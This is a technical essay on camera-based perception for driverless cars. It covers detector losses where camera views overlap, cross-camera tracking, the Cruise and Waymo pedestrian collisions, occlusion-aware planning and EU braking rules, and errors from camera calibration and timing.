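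If a cyclist is split between two cameras' views and both halves pass the detection threshold, late fusion may record two cyclists instead of one. A rule that merges bounding boxes too readily may instead combine the cyclist with a child riding close behind, and the planner then has no separate record of the child if the two move apart.

Other errors appear only over time. A tracker is software that links detections from one moment to the next to give each object a history. It may close the cyclist's track at the boundary and open a new one, as if the first cyclist had vanished and another had appeared. Every box can still be correct, so mAP doesn't change, but the new track lacks the cyclist's earlier history, including any sign of drifting towards the car's lane.

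The new track may also have no speed estimate at first, because many trackers calculate speed from successive positions. If each position has an independent error of about 0.5 m and the positions are 0.1 s apart, the first speed estimate has a typical error of √2 × 0.5 / 0.1 ≈ 7 m/s, which is more than most cyclists' speed. With positions a full second apart, the error falls to about 0.7 m/s, but a car at 10 m/s travels 10 m in that time. Errors in neighbouring images tend to be similar, so a real tracker would do better, but it would still need time to recover an accurate speed. BEVFormer is less exposed to this problem because it keeps its memory in a grid of locations rather than a list of tracks.

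### The overlap should be the easy part

In principle, distance is easier to measure in an overlap region than anywhere else around the car. Two cameras at different positions image the same object, and a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. After correction for the directions in which the cameras point, the distance is

$$z = \frac{f\,b}{\delta}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the cameras and δ the shift in pixels, called the disparity. With f = 1,143 and cameras 1 m apart, an object 20 m away shifts by 57 pixels. An error of one pixel changes the distance by only about 35 cm.

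Two detectors scored lower on objects visible to more than one camera than on objects overall. Wang and colleagues tested them on the 18,147 boxes in the nuScenes validation set whose centre is visible to more than one camera, 9.7% of the total. The stronger of two versions of their own detector, DETR3D, reached an mAP of 26.8% on these boxes, compared with 34.6% on all boxes. FCOS3D, an older late-fusion detector, reached 22.9%, compared with 32.1% on all boxes.

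Wang and colleagues base their finding about the advantage of early fusion on these scores. DETR3D led FCOS3D by more in the overlap (3.9 points) than overall (2.5 points). But DETR3D still scored 7.8 points lower in the overlap than overall, compared with a drop of 9.2 points for FCOS3D, so joint processing removed only a small part of the loss.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Graph-DETR3D*, made the same comparison and found losses of 9.2 points for DETR3D and 9.5 for FCOS3D. They are less clear about what counts as overlap. They sort objects by the number of images that contain the object's centre, as Wang and colleagues do, but also describe an object as in the overlap if any of its box's eight corners falls in two adjacent images. The corner rule would include many more objects, such as a lorry with its centre in one image and its bumper in the next. FCOS3D's overlap scores in the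 two papers are almost identical (22.9% and 22.6%), which suggests that Chen, Li and colleagues used the centre rule.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to truncation. That is plausible for large vehicles but can't be the whole explanation, because a pedestrian 10 m away spans about 3° and so appears whole in both images when in the middle of a 15° overlap. Objects in the overlap may also differ from others in type, distance or direction of travel, and neither paper controls for these differences.

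### Three attempts to recover the loss

DETR3D samples the images only at an object's expected centre, so if a lorry's centre is in the front image and its cab is in the front-left one, it takes nothing from the cab. Chen and colleagues have the network choose several more 3D points around the expected centre and project each into all the images, so that some land on the cab. mAP rose by 3.1 points, to 28.1%, where the cameras' views overlap, and by 0.8 points elsewhere.

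They also tried moving the extra points within the image instead of in 3D, but these points can't reach a neighbouring image if the centre is in only one. This version scored 31.1% over the whole region on a reduced training set, against 31.9% for their complete system. The complete system also includes a new way of resizing training images, and without it the 3D points scored 31.1% too. Unless the image-based version was also trained with the new resizing, the comparison doesn't show an advantage in choosing the points in 3D.

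Roh, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *ORA3D*, observed that DETR3D produced clusters of false detections in overlap regions. They concluded that the network was still identifying objects image by image and making little use of the second view, so they added two tasks to its training. In the first, the network learns to predict the disparity of each pixel in the overlap, using the output of a conventional stereo-matching program as the correct answers. In the second, a small classifier is trained to tell from an object's features whether it came from an overlap region, while the detector is trained to produce features that make this impossible. The second task is meant to give a bus near the edge of an image the same kind of features as a bus in the middle.

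ORA3D reached an mAP of 26.4% in the overlap. Roh and colleagues compare this with 23.1% for DETR3D, but that is the weaker of the two versions that Wang and colleagues published, and the stronger one had already scored 26.8%. The improvement in position is more convincing. The average error fell to 68 cm, from 81 cm for the stronger DETR3D, as one would hope from training on stereo.

*A Simple Baseline for Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces a detector called SimMOD. It first finds candidate objects in each image, then refines each candidate with features from all the images that contain it.

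| Detector | mAP, all objects | mAP, overlap region | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.1% | 22.9% | 9.2 |
| DETR3D | 34.6% | 26.8% | 7.8 |
| Graph-DETR3D | 35.1% | 28.1% | 7.0 |
| ORA3D | 36.7% | 26.4% | 10.3 |
| SimMOD | 36.6% | 29.7% | 6.9 |

The detectors differ in training and network size, so small differences between rows mean little, but all of them lose about 7 to 10 points in the overlap, including those designed to do well there. The results date from 2021 and 2022, and detectors have improved a great deal since. But the overlap holds only about a tenth of the boxes, so one can't tell from a higher overall score whether accuracy there has caught up.

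*AmodalBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic labelling often misses partly visible objects or misplaces their boxes, and that detectors then learn from these labels during training. The paper's program generates a complete 3D shape from the image that shows the most of an object, then fits the shape to lidar points. It also uses shared lidar points to identify when two images show the same object. A car without lidar can't do this on the road, but its developer can use lidar on the vehicles that collect training data.

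### Keeping one identity across cameras

Handoff between cameras needs a tracker as well as a detector. *MUTR3D* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) states that trackers often lose objects that cross the boundary between views, and tries to prevent this by tracking them in 3D across all cameras. It extends DETR3D's object queries over time. Once a query has detected the overtaking cyclist, it stays assigned to that cyclist and stores their 3D position, predicted speed and features from earlier images.

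Before each new set of images, the software moves the query's position according to the predicted speed and the car's own motion. It then projects the position into every camera and takes features from whichever images contain it. When the cyclist leaves the rear-left view, the projected point falls within the front-left image, so no separate step is needed to match the cyclist between cameras. The software deletes a query only after its confidence has stayed below 0.35 for five frames in a row, which is 2.5 s at two frames per second. This is far longer than it takes to pass the blind wedge at 10 m/s.

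On the nuScenes validation set, MUTR3D scored 0.294 for tracking accuracy, a measure that combines missed objects, false detections and identity switches. SimpleTrack, a conventional tracker that links DETR3D's boxes by their 3D positions, scored 0.293. However, MUTR3D switched identities 3,822 times, compared with SimpleTrack's 1,695. The accuracy scores are nearly equal because the formula gives an identity switch the same weight as one missed box in one frame, even though the switch may discard several seconds of an object's history.

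*MUTR3D* reports two averages for speed error. The new tracker's error was slightly lower at the confidence setting that gave each tracker its best accuracy (0.77 against 0.84 m/s), but higher when averaged over all settings (1.55 against 1.34 m/s).

All these figures cover the whole dataset and don't break down identity switches by location, so they don't establish which tracker is better at handoff. An eight-second sequence in the paper does show the tracker following two cars correctly while image edges cut them off. SimpleTrack's result suggests that a tracker working on merged 3D boxes can manage without a special mechanism for changing cameras, provided the boxes' positions stay consistent between cameras. If the estimated distance jumps by 2 m when the second camera takes over, the tracker may treat the cyclist as a new object.

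### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 6 m. One of its cameras captured part of her body the whole time. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It had lidar as well as cameras, and no one was on board.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline from that filing in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

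| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | A lidar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her correctly and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk against the signal and crosses the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a human-driven Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The taxi's system loses continuous track of her |
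| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The system orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Soon afterwards, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path conflicted with the taxi's own, not whether the pedestrian and the Nissan might collide.

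After the Nissan hit her, the system classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 s before the taxi reached her. The taxi braked because its software detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it could not reliably classify what was there. Occupancy grids are meant to handle such cases, but here the taxi braked too late.

Whether the taxi could have avoided her depends on when it should have reacted. Cruise's summary describes the impact as unavoidable. Exponent calculated that a braking request 0.78 s before contact would have prevented it, but she landed in the lane at that moment, so a system that waited for her to land would have had no processing time. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her. Koopman objects that the warning came two seconds earlier, when a vehicle in the next lane struck her in full view of the taxi's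 sensors.

The dragging had a different cause. According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, its cars would either stay in place or pull over out of traffic after a collision, depending on factors such as whether the impact was frontal or from the side. The taxi had hit the pedestrian with its front bumper, but the software classified the impact as a side collision. It relied on the tracked positions of objects just before impact, when the taxi's own bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. A map error also contributed, because the system didn't recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

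So the taxi set off to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving. The wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The system briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The taxi stopped because her trapped body made the left front wheel slip, and the software responded to the car's abnormal motion. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 m.

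Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but didn't mention it when they briefed state and federal regulators that day. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled its software on 7 November, according to NHTSA records. The recall report describes a risk that the car would pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

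### In the image but not in the scene model

The taxi had no gap in coverage on its left side, where the camera imaged the pedestrian's legs for almost nine seconds. Coverage does not guarantee detection, and a pair of legs beside a wheel looks very different from the upright, whole pedestrian the system had tracked for half a minute. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the crash as a reminder to look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults.

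The system's loss of the pedestrian's identity mattered as much as its partial view of her. A record of a pedestrian next to the car would have given the system good reason to connect the legs with her, or at least to keep the car stopped. The taxi started moving again 2.1 s after its last correct classification. A tracker that keeps an unseen object for 2.5 s, as MUTR3D does, might still have held her track, but its estimated position would have been little more than a guess, since a person thrown from a moving car doesn't follow the motion that a tracker predicts.

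The crash is weak evidence about cars that rely on cameras alone. Lidar made the first detection, and the taxi's bodywork blocked the lidar at the critical moment. The system lost track of the pedestrian while she was still in front of the taxi. The decision to move also depended on the wrong impact type, the map error and a rule that allowed the car to pull over without asking anyone. It isn't known whether classifying the pedestrian's legs would have overridden that rule. The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both it and the accompanying legal report present Cruise as favourably as possible. One crash also can't establish how often a system overlooks part of a person.

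The car didn't need to keep track of the pedestrian to stay where it was, even if some Cruise employees were right that tracking her through such an impact was unrealistic. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath, and that it wait briefly for a remote operator. Waiting would hold up traffic, for which robotaxis in San Francisco had already drawn heavy criticism, but it would protect a trapped person even when the software fails to recognise the person's legs.

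## Objects that no camera on the car can see

A child standing behind a parked van appears in none of the car's images, however many cameras the car has. Better detectors and trackers can recover some of the information a car loses at the boundary between two camera views, but they need at least a few pixels of the object. If the child is completely hidden, safety depends largely on how fast the car is going when the child comes out.

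### What counts as occlusion

A point is occluded from a camera when it lies in the camera's field of view but something opaque blocks the straight line from the point to the lens. An object is partially occluded when some of the surface the camera would otherwise see is occluded, and fully occluded when all of it is. An adult visible from the chest up behind a parked car is partially occluded, while a small child behind the same car may be fully occluded.

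Occlusion needs different remedies from other causes of missed objects. A wider lens or an extra camera can cover a blind region, and the next camera's image often contains the rest of a truncated object. Dirt on a lens also blocks light, but it covers the same pixels in every image until someone cleans the lens, whereas the area hidden by a van changes shape as the car drives past.

The bounding boxes in the nuScenes dataset are of little use for studying full occlusion. The dataset grades each object by how much of it is visible across all six camera images, but the lowest grade covers everything up to 40%, so it doesn't separate fully hidden objects from partly visible ones. If a van also hides a child from the lidar and radar, the child usually has no box, and a detector isn't penalized for missing that child.

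### Unobserved space is not empty space

If a detector reports no pedestrian near a parked van, either the cameras had a clear view of the pavement and nobody was there, or the van blocked their view. The detector outputs the same list of boxes in both cases. For a pixel that shows the side of the van, the space between the lens and the van is free, and the space behind the van is unobserved.

Occ3D, a benchmark for occupancy grids, uses lidar to label each cube of space as occupied if laser pulses returned from it, free if pulses only passed through it, and unobserved if none reached it. It then traces each camera's lines of sight and marks the cubes behind the first occupied one as unobserved by that camera. The labels combine lidar readings from many moments, so a cube hidden from the cameras at one moment may still have a label from an earlier or later reading.

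Scores often count only the cubes that the cameras could observe, as CVT-Occ's do. This avoids penalizing the network for errors in space the cameras can't see, such as behind a van, but it leaves the network's outputs for those hidden cubes unchecked. Nothing corrects these outputs if training skips the hidden cubes too, while including them teaches the network to predict what is usually behind a van.

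Space hidden from the cameras is usually empty. If a child stands behind one parked van in a thousand, a network that always predicts "free" is right 999 times and misses the child once. A well-calibrated network would give a 0.1% chance of a child, but a planner that ignores everything below 40% would still treat the space as open road. A network can also predict a vehicle in hidden space that is actually empty, making the car brake unnecessarily.

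The planner therefore needs a third value for unobserved cells, or a separate map of what the cameras have covered. An end-to-end network that outputs only a path has no such map, but it may still slow down beside parked vans if it was trained on recordings of drivers who did so.

### When another viewpoint helps

A second camera on the same car can see around a narrow obstacle. Suppose two forward-facing cameras are a distance b apart, and an obstacle of width w stands at distance d. Each camera has a hidden strip behind the obstacle. At a greater distance z, the two strips don't overlap if

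$$b \ge \frac{w\,z}{z-d}$$

If a pedestrian 20 m away is behind a post that is 20 cm wide and 3 m away, two cameras 24 cm apart are enough for at least one of them to see the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is instead behind a van that is 2 m wide and 10 m away, the cameras would have to be 4 m apart, which is more than the width of a car.

Earlier images may show the pedestrian before the van blocked the view, which is why BEVFormer's memory improved its recall on mostly hidden objects. That information quickly becomes outdated, since a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s and has been hidden for 2 s could be anywhere within 3 m of where the cameras last saw them. Earlier images can also show that a space was empty. If the cameras saw that the gap between two vans was empty a second ago, anyone in it now must have entered since.

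Neither method helps with a child who gets out of a parked car on the far side and runs around it. The parked car is too wide for the second camera to see around, and no earlier image contains the child. Another vehicle or a roadside camera might have a clear view, and Gong and colleagues review systems that share such views. These systems depend on another vehicle or camera being in the right place, and communication delays make the shared positions out of date.

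### How much time a car needs

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles contains a condition that links speed to the time available. Under point 1.4.2 of Annex III, the car must avoid a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian who moves into its lane if

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

TTC, the time to collision, is the time until impact if nobody changed speed. It is measured when the other road user is more than 30 cm inside the lane. The relative speed v_rel is in metres per second, and for a pedestrian crossing at right angles it is the car's own speed. β is the car's maximum deceleration, 6 m/s². ρ is the time the car needs to start emergency braking, 0.1 s, and τ is the time the brakes then take to reach full deceleration, 0.3 s. Other values of β and τ apply to vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers.

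At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and 50 km/h (13.89 m/s), the thresholds are

$$\frac{8.33}{12} + 0.1 + 0.15 \approx 0.94\ \text{s}, \qquad \frac{13.89}{12} + 0.1 + 0.15 \approx 1.41\ \text{s}$$

These values match the figures in the Commission's table. Multiplying them by the car's speed gives distances of 7.9 m and 19.5 m. When the speed rises by two thirds, the distance becomes about two and a half times as long.

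The 0.1 s value for ρ is hard for camera software to meet. The full version of BEVFormer needs about 0.6 s per update, and many systems need more than one image to confirm a detection.

### A child runs out from behind a van

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van when the front of the car is a distance D away. The child may freeze in the lane, so the car has to stop short. With T = ρ + τ/2, its stopping distance is about vT + v²/2β, which is the Commission's threshold multiplied by v. Setting this equal to D gives the highest speed from which the car can stop:

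$$v_{\max} = \beta\left(\sqrt{T^2 + \frac{2D}{\beta}} - T\right)$$

| Distance when the child appears | Highest speed, braking starts after 0.1 s | Highest speed, braking starts after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 23 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 10 m | 34 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 15 m | 43 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 20 m | 51 km/h | 43 km/h |

The planner doesn't know D in advance, because the child can run out at any moment. If the child appears when the car is very close, the front of the car has already passed before the child reaches its path. The dangerous distances are those at which the car is too close to stop but too far away to get past first. They disappear only if the car can stop within the distance it covers while the child is running from the van to the car's path. If that run takes a time t, the speed must satisfy

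$$v \le 2\beta\,(t - T)$$

A child running at 3 m/s crosses a 1 m gap in 0.33 s. With the Commission's values, the car may go no faster than 3.6 km/h, a slow walking pace. For a 2 m gap, the limit is 18 km/h. If the car takes half a second to start braking, no speed is low enough for the 1 m gap, because the child crosses it before braking begins. Even within these limits, the child could run into the side of the car.

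The regulation doesn't require this much. The condition in point 1.4.2 applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 s before entering the lane. A child running at 3 m/s covers 2.2 m in that time, so the van would have to be parked about 1.9 m from the lane for the condition to apply. Most parked vans are closer. A separate point covers obstructed pedestrians and requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car that brakes from 50 km/h and hits the child at 30 km/h satisfies that point, although the manufacturer must still show that the system as a whole is free of unreasonable risk.

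Automated parking now has a stricter rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits automated parking systems to 30 km/h, and the manufacturer may have to set a lower maximum for a narrow car park. The car must adapt its speed "in an anticipatory manner" and avoid all collisions with road users who cross its path or cut in. The required tests include obstructed moving objects. A rule this strict is easier to apply in a car park than on a city street, because driving slowly in a car park adds little delay.

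### Planning for someone who may not be there

Hidden road users have contributed to several crashes of driverless cars. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, list three in which a Waymo vehicle hit a car or cyclist hidden by another vehicle. A city bus blocked the view in October 2023, a delivery truck in February 2024 and an SUV in April 2024. The injuries were minor, and the human drivers and cyclist involved also failed to avoid the collisions.

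An occlusion-aware planner assumes that space the sensors cannot see may contain a road user. *Nyberg and colleagues*' planner tracks every position that a hidden vehicle could occupy. At each step it expands this set by how far such a vehicle could have moved, then removes the positions that the sensors now show to be empty. It chooses the path that scores best if nobody appears, but considers only paths that would let the car brake safely if somebody does.

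Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill. The car aims for 54 km/h, but its view ahead shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. With a planner that ignores hidden space, the car keeps its speed and can't stop for a stationary car behind the crest. Adding a safety check that can override the planner prevents the crash, but the car brakes hard whether or not anything is there, then accelerates until the check intervenes again. With the full planner, the car slows down gently in advance. Given the simulation's 0.2 s delay and braking of 5 m/s², stopping within 15 m requires a speed of about 41 km/h.

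The safety guarantee has two limits that matter for a car with only cameras. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, so a network that marks hidden space as empty would undermine the method. They suggest treating the edges of the visible area as possibly occluded too. The guarantee also covers only hidden road users who obey traffic rules, so it may not cover a child who runs into the road.

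Critics usually object that such planners drive too cautiously. On a street lined with parked cars, a child could be behind any of them, and the 3.6 km/h limit shows how slowly a car might have to drive under a strict guarantee. One response is to weigh the risk instead of excluding it. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) places imaginary "phantom" vehicles in hidden areas, estimates the risk they pose and derives speed limits from it. It ignores any that couldn't reach the car's path within the planning period.

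*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured in simulation how much caution slows a car. It inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic and controlled when each one came into view. It then searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would still avoid the collision once the road user was visible. The table gives results for tests in which the search found none, so only a car that had anticipated the hazard could avoid the collision. Distance is the median over four seconds with the hidden road user removed.

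| Simulated driver | Collisions, pedestrians | Distance | Collisions, vehicles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to what is visible | 100% | 40.9 m | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Drives slower everywhere | 11.6% | 23.9 m | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
| Assumes hidden road users | 23.7% | 17.1 m | 16.0% | 49.3 m |

In the pedestrian tests, the driver that assumed hidden road users averaged about 15 km/h and still crashed twice as often as the one that simply drove slower. It did somewhat better in the vehicle tests, where it covered a third more ground with modestly more collisions. The slower drivers may have avoided some collisions through lucky timing, because a late car may not be there when the pedestrian crosses. When Ma and colleagues also required the car to arrive roughly on time and respond safely, both cautious drivers succeeded in less than 10% of the pedestrian tests.

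Driving moderately slower can greatly reduce the need for anticipation. When Ma and colleagues regenerated the tests with a reference car that drove 20% slower, the car could avoid a collision by reacting alone in about half of the pedestrian and cyclist cases that had required anticipation.

Better reactions also help. Ma and colleagues found 56 collisions by the planner PDM-Closed that disappeared when they made the obstacles transparent. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the hidden road user appeared. They also trained another planner, LatentDriver, on examples of successful avoidance. In tests where it was possible to react in time, its collision rate was 23.7%, compared with 78.4% after the same amount of training on ordinary driving alone. It also drove more slowly, but that explains only part of the improvement, because the rate still fell from 77.1% to 42.0%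 in the tests where it covered at least as much ground as the version trained on ordinary driving. These simulations computed visibility from geometry and used no camera images, so a real car would also have to detect the road user.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child who had been hidden behind an SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had lidar as well as cameras, but neither could detect the child through the SUV. The case therefore concerns line of sight and speed, and provides little evidence about cars that use only cameras.

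The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The child got out of the fifth on the side away from the Waymo car, then ran across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The front right of the car hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

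NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked and mentions other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the Waymo car, instead describes a queue at a stop sign. In either case, the Waymo car was passing a row of stationary vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA set out to examine whether it had exercised "appropriate caution" and how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones.

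According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Waymo estimates, using its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If that estimate is right, the human driver's impact would have had more than five times the energy.

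The main criticism is that comparing the car with a human driver in "the same situation" assumes the human would be driving at the same speed. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that the comparison should be with a careful and competent driver who had already adapted to the visible risks. He points out that a child appearing between vehicles is to be expected at school drop-off. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver would not have needed a panic stop, because they would have driven differently or taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release the video.

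Koopman thinks the comparison uses Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", although the company's statement doesn't name the model. If he is right, Waymo's own research supports his objection. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues say that the modelled driver behaves as the Waymo car did before the conflict, including travelling at the same speed. They class "managing occlusions" as conflict avoidance, which the model isn't designed to test. The model sets a demanding standard for reactions because its driver is always attentive, but it can't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed.

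The published speeds give a rough idea of how much this matters. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the initial speed. Since √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9, a car doing just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child if she had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked equally hard. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 m earlier, it would have stopped slightly short of her.

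If the car and the human driver both brake at the Commission's 6 m/s² and the car takes 0.1 s to start braking, Waymo's figures imply that the human would have stopped in time from about 13 mph (21 km/h). A driver with slower reactions than the car could therefore have avoided the child by choosing a lower speed. These estimates use rounded speeds and assumed braking, and nobody has established how fast careful drivers pass that queue. The car was well below the 25 mph limit, but it had just turned left from a stop sign, so its speed may have reflected caution or it may still have been accelerating.

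Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model, Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. The company says ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict. Applying such a model from the moment the car turned into the street could test the car's choice of speed as well as its braking. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention the Santa Monica collision.

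## Calibration and timing errors between cameras

A car's software can miscalculate a pedestrian's position even when the cameras image that person perfectly. The projection equation requires each camera's position and orientation, which the software takes from stored values. The software also needs the time each camera took its image, because traffic keeps moving. Calibration measures a camera's intrinsics and extrinsics. Extrinsic drift is a later change in the camera's real position or orientation that the stored values don't reflect. Drift shifts the whole scene in a single-camera system, and in a multi-camera system it also produces conflicting positions for the same object where the cameras' views overlap.

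### How the stored values go wrong

Some errors arise at the factory. Brackets and windscreens vary within a tolerance, so no two cars of the same model have their cameras at exactly the same angles. A wrong setting has a similar effect. *ABS Module and Frontview Camera Module Reprogramming* describes a General Motors recall in which dealers had to recalibrate the driver-assistance camera to the car's correct wheelbase, with no parts needed.

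Repairs can also cause calibration errors, since a new windscreen moves any camera mounted on it. Nissan's *Intelligent Around View Monitor Camera Calibration* requires calibration after a garage replaces any of the surround-view cameras or their control module. Tesla's service instructions include clearing the stored camera calibration after work on the front camera.

Heat bends camera mounts, and a minor parking knock can turn a camera without cracking its lens. In roadside cameras, thermal expansion, structural change and remounting cause lasting drift, while vibration from passing lorries causes brief disturbances (Du, He and Lu, 2026, *RECO*).

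Load on the suspension tilts the whole car. If luggage lowers the rear of a car with a 2.9 m wheelbase by 2.5 cm, the body tips nose-up by half a degree. All the cameras tip together, so their alignment relative to one another doesn't change, and comparing their images won't reveal the error.

Timing errors have two main causes. Cameras with unsynchronised triggers take their images at different moments, and most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row. If that takes 30 ms, a car crossing at 20 m/s moves 60 cm between the top row and the bottom one, so it appears slanted in the image. Some offsets between cameras are deliberate. On the nuScenes cars, each camera fired as the spinning lidar swept past the centre of that camera's view, so neighbouring front and side cameras took their images about 8 ms apart.

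### Half a degree and a twentieth of a second

Take a level camera 1.5 m above a flat road and a pedestrian whose shoes touch the road 30 m ahead. The ray to the shoes slopes down by 2.86°. If the camera has sagged by half a degree without the software registering it, the shoes appear about 10 pixels too high in the image, and the software calculates a slope of only 2.36°. If the camera points half a degree too high, it calculates 3.36°. The two distances are

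$$\frac{1.5}{\tan 2.36^\circ} \approx 36.4\ \text{m}, \qquad \frac{1.5}{\tan 3.36^\circ} \approx 25.5\ \text{m}$$

The sagging camera is more dangerous, because the car has 6 m less room to stop than the planner calculates. The same error in yaw (left–right rotation) shifts the pedestrian's estimated position sideways by 30 m × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.26 m.

| True distance | Calculated, camera half a degree too low | Calculated, camera half a degree too high | Sideways shift, yaw off by half a degree |
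|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10.6 m | 9.4 m | 0.09 m |
| 30 m | 36.4 m | 25.5 m | 0.26 m |
| 60 m | 92 m | 44 m | 0.52 m |

The error in an object's estimated position grows in proportion to distance when the camera's yaw is wrong, and roughly with the square of distance when its pitch is wrong. But if the camera is 5 cm from where the software places it, objects' estimated positions shift by about 5 cm at any range, which matters most close to the car. Du and colleagues make the same distinction for roadside cameras.

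Lift-Splat-Shoot estimates distance from the image itself instead of assuming a flat road, so half a degree of pitch error would only raise or lower the pedestrian's features by 26 cm, which makes no difference in its flat grid. But a network may well have learned to judge distance partly from where the pedestrian's shoes appear in the image, in which case it would repeat some of the flat-road error.

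The position error caused by a timing error depends on speed. A car crossing the road at 20 m/s covers 1 m in 50 ms, so two images taken 50 ms apart show it in positions 1 m apart. The software can correct for its own car's motion if it has accurate timestamps. To correct for the motion of other vehicles, it also needs their speeds, which it may still be estimating.

### What the errors do in the overlap region

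Suppose the pedestrian at 30 m is where the views of two cameras overlap, and one camera is correctly aligned while the other has sagged by half a degree. Under the flat-road assumption, the first camera gives a distance of 30 m and the second 36.4 m. Late fusion that merges only detections within 2 m of each other then reports two pedestrians. If features are instead fused in a grid of half-metre cells, the pedestrian's features from the two cameras end up about 13 cells apart.

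A yaw error of half a degree has a smaller effect, moving a pedestrian at 30 m by 0.26 m, or about half a cell, so the two boxes would still merge. The error matters more if the software uses the overlap to measure distance by stereo. With the cameras 1 m apart, the pedestrian shifts by 38 pixels between the two images. Half a degree of yaw changes this shift by about 10 pixels, and the measured distance becomes 24 m or 41 m, depending on the direction of the error. Stereo therefore works only if the cameras' relative angle is accurate to a small fraction of a degree.

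A 50 ms gap can ruin the stereo measurement of the crossing car, because the car moves 1 m in that time, which is also the distance between the cameras. Depending on which camera fires first, the car's shift between the two images either doubles, which halves the measured distance to 15 m, or disappears, which makes the car appear infinitely far away.

Timing errors also affect the handoff of a tracked car from one camera to another. If a tracker receives a position every 0.1 s and the second camera's images are 50 ms later than the software assumes, the car appears to jump an extra metre at the handoff, and its calculated speed is wrong by 10 m/s for one step.

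### A recall of 1,337 Teslas

In May 2023, Tesla began investigating a rise in the number of new cars whose forward-facing cameras had a pitch angle outside the specification. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA that July, covers 1,337 Model S, Model X and Model Y cars and estimates that 80% of them had the defect. The recall concerned driver assistance in cars built after Tesla began relying on cameras alone.

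The reported danger was that automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning and lane keeping could be unavailable without any alert to the driver, who might go on relying on them. By 14 July, Tesla had 83 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

Switching off a feature that relies on a misaligned camera is reasonable, but the driver has to be told. According to Tesla's *Forward-Facing Camera Pitch Adjustment*, the company identified the affected cars partly from pitch data recorded on board, so the relevant information was available in the cars. Inspecting and adjusting the cameras took less than 20 minutes. For new cars, Tesla narrowed the range of angles permitted at the factory and added a check before delivery, which suggests the old range left too little margin.

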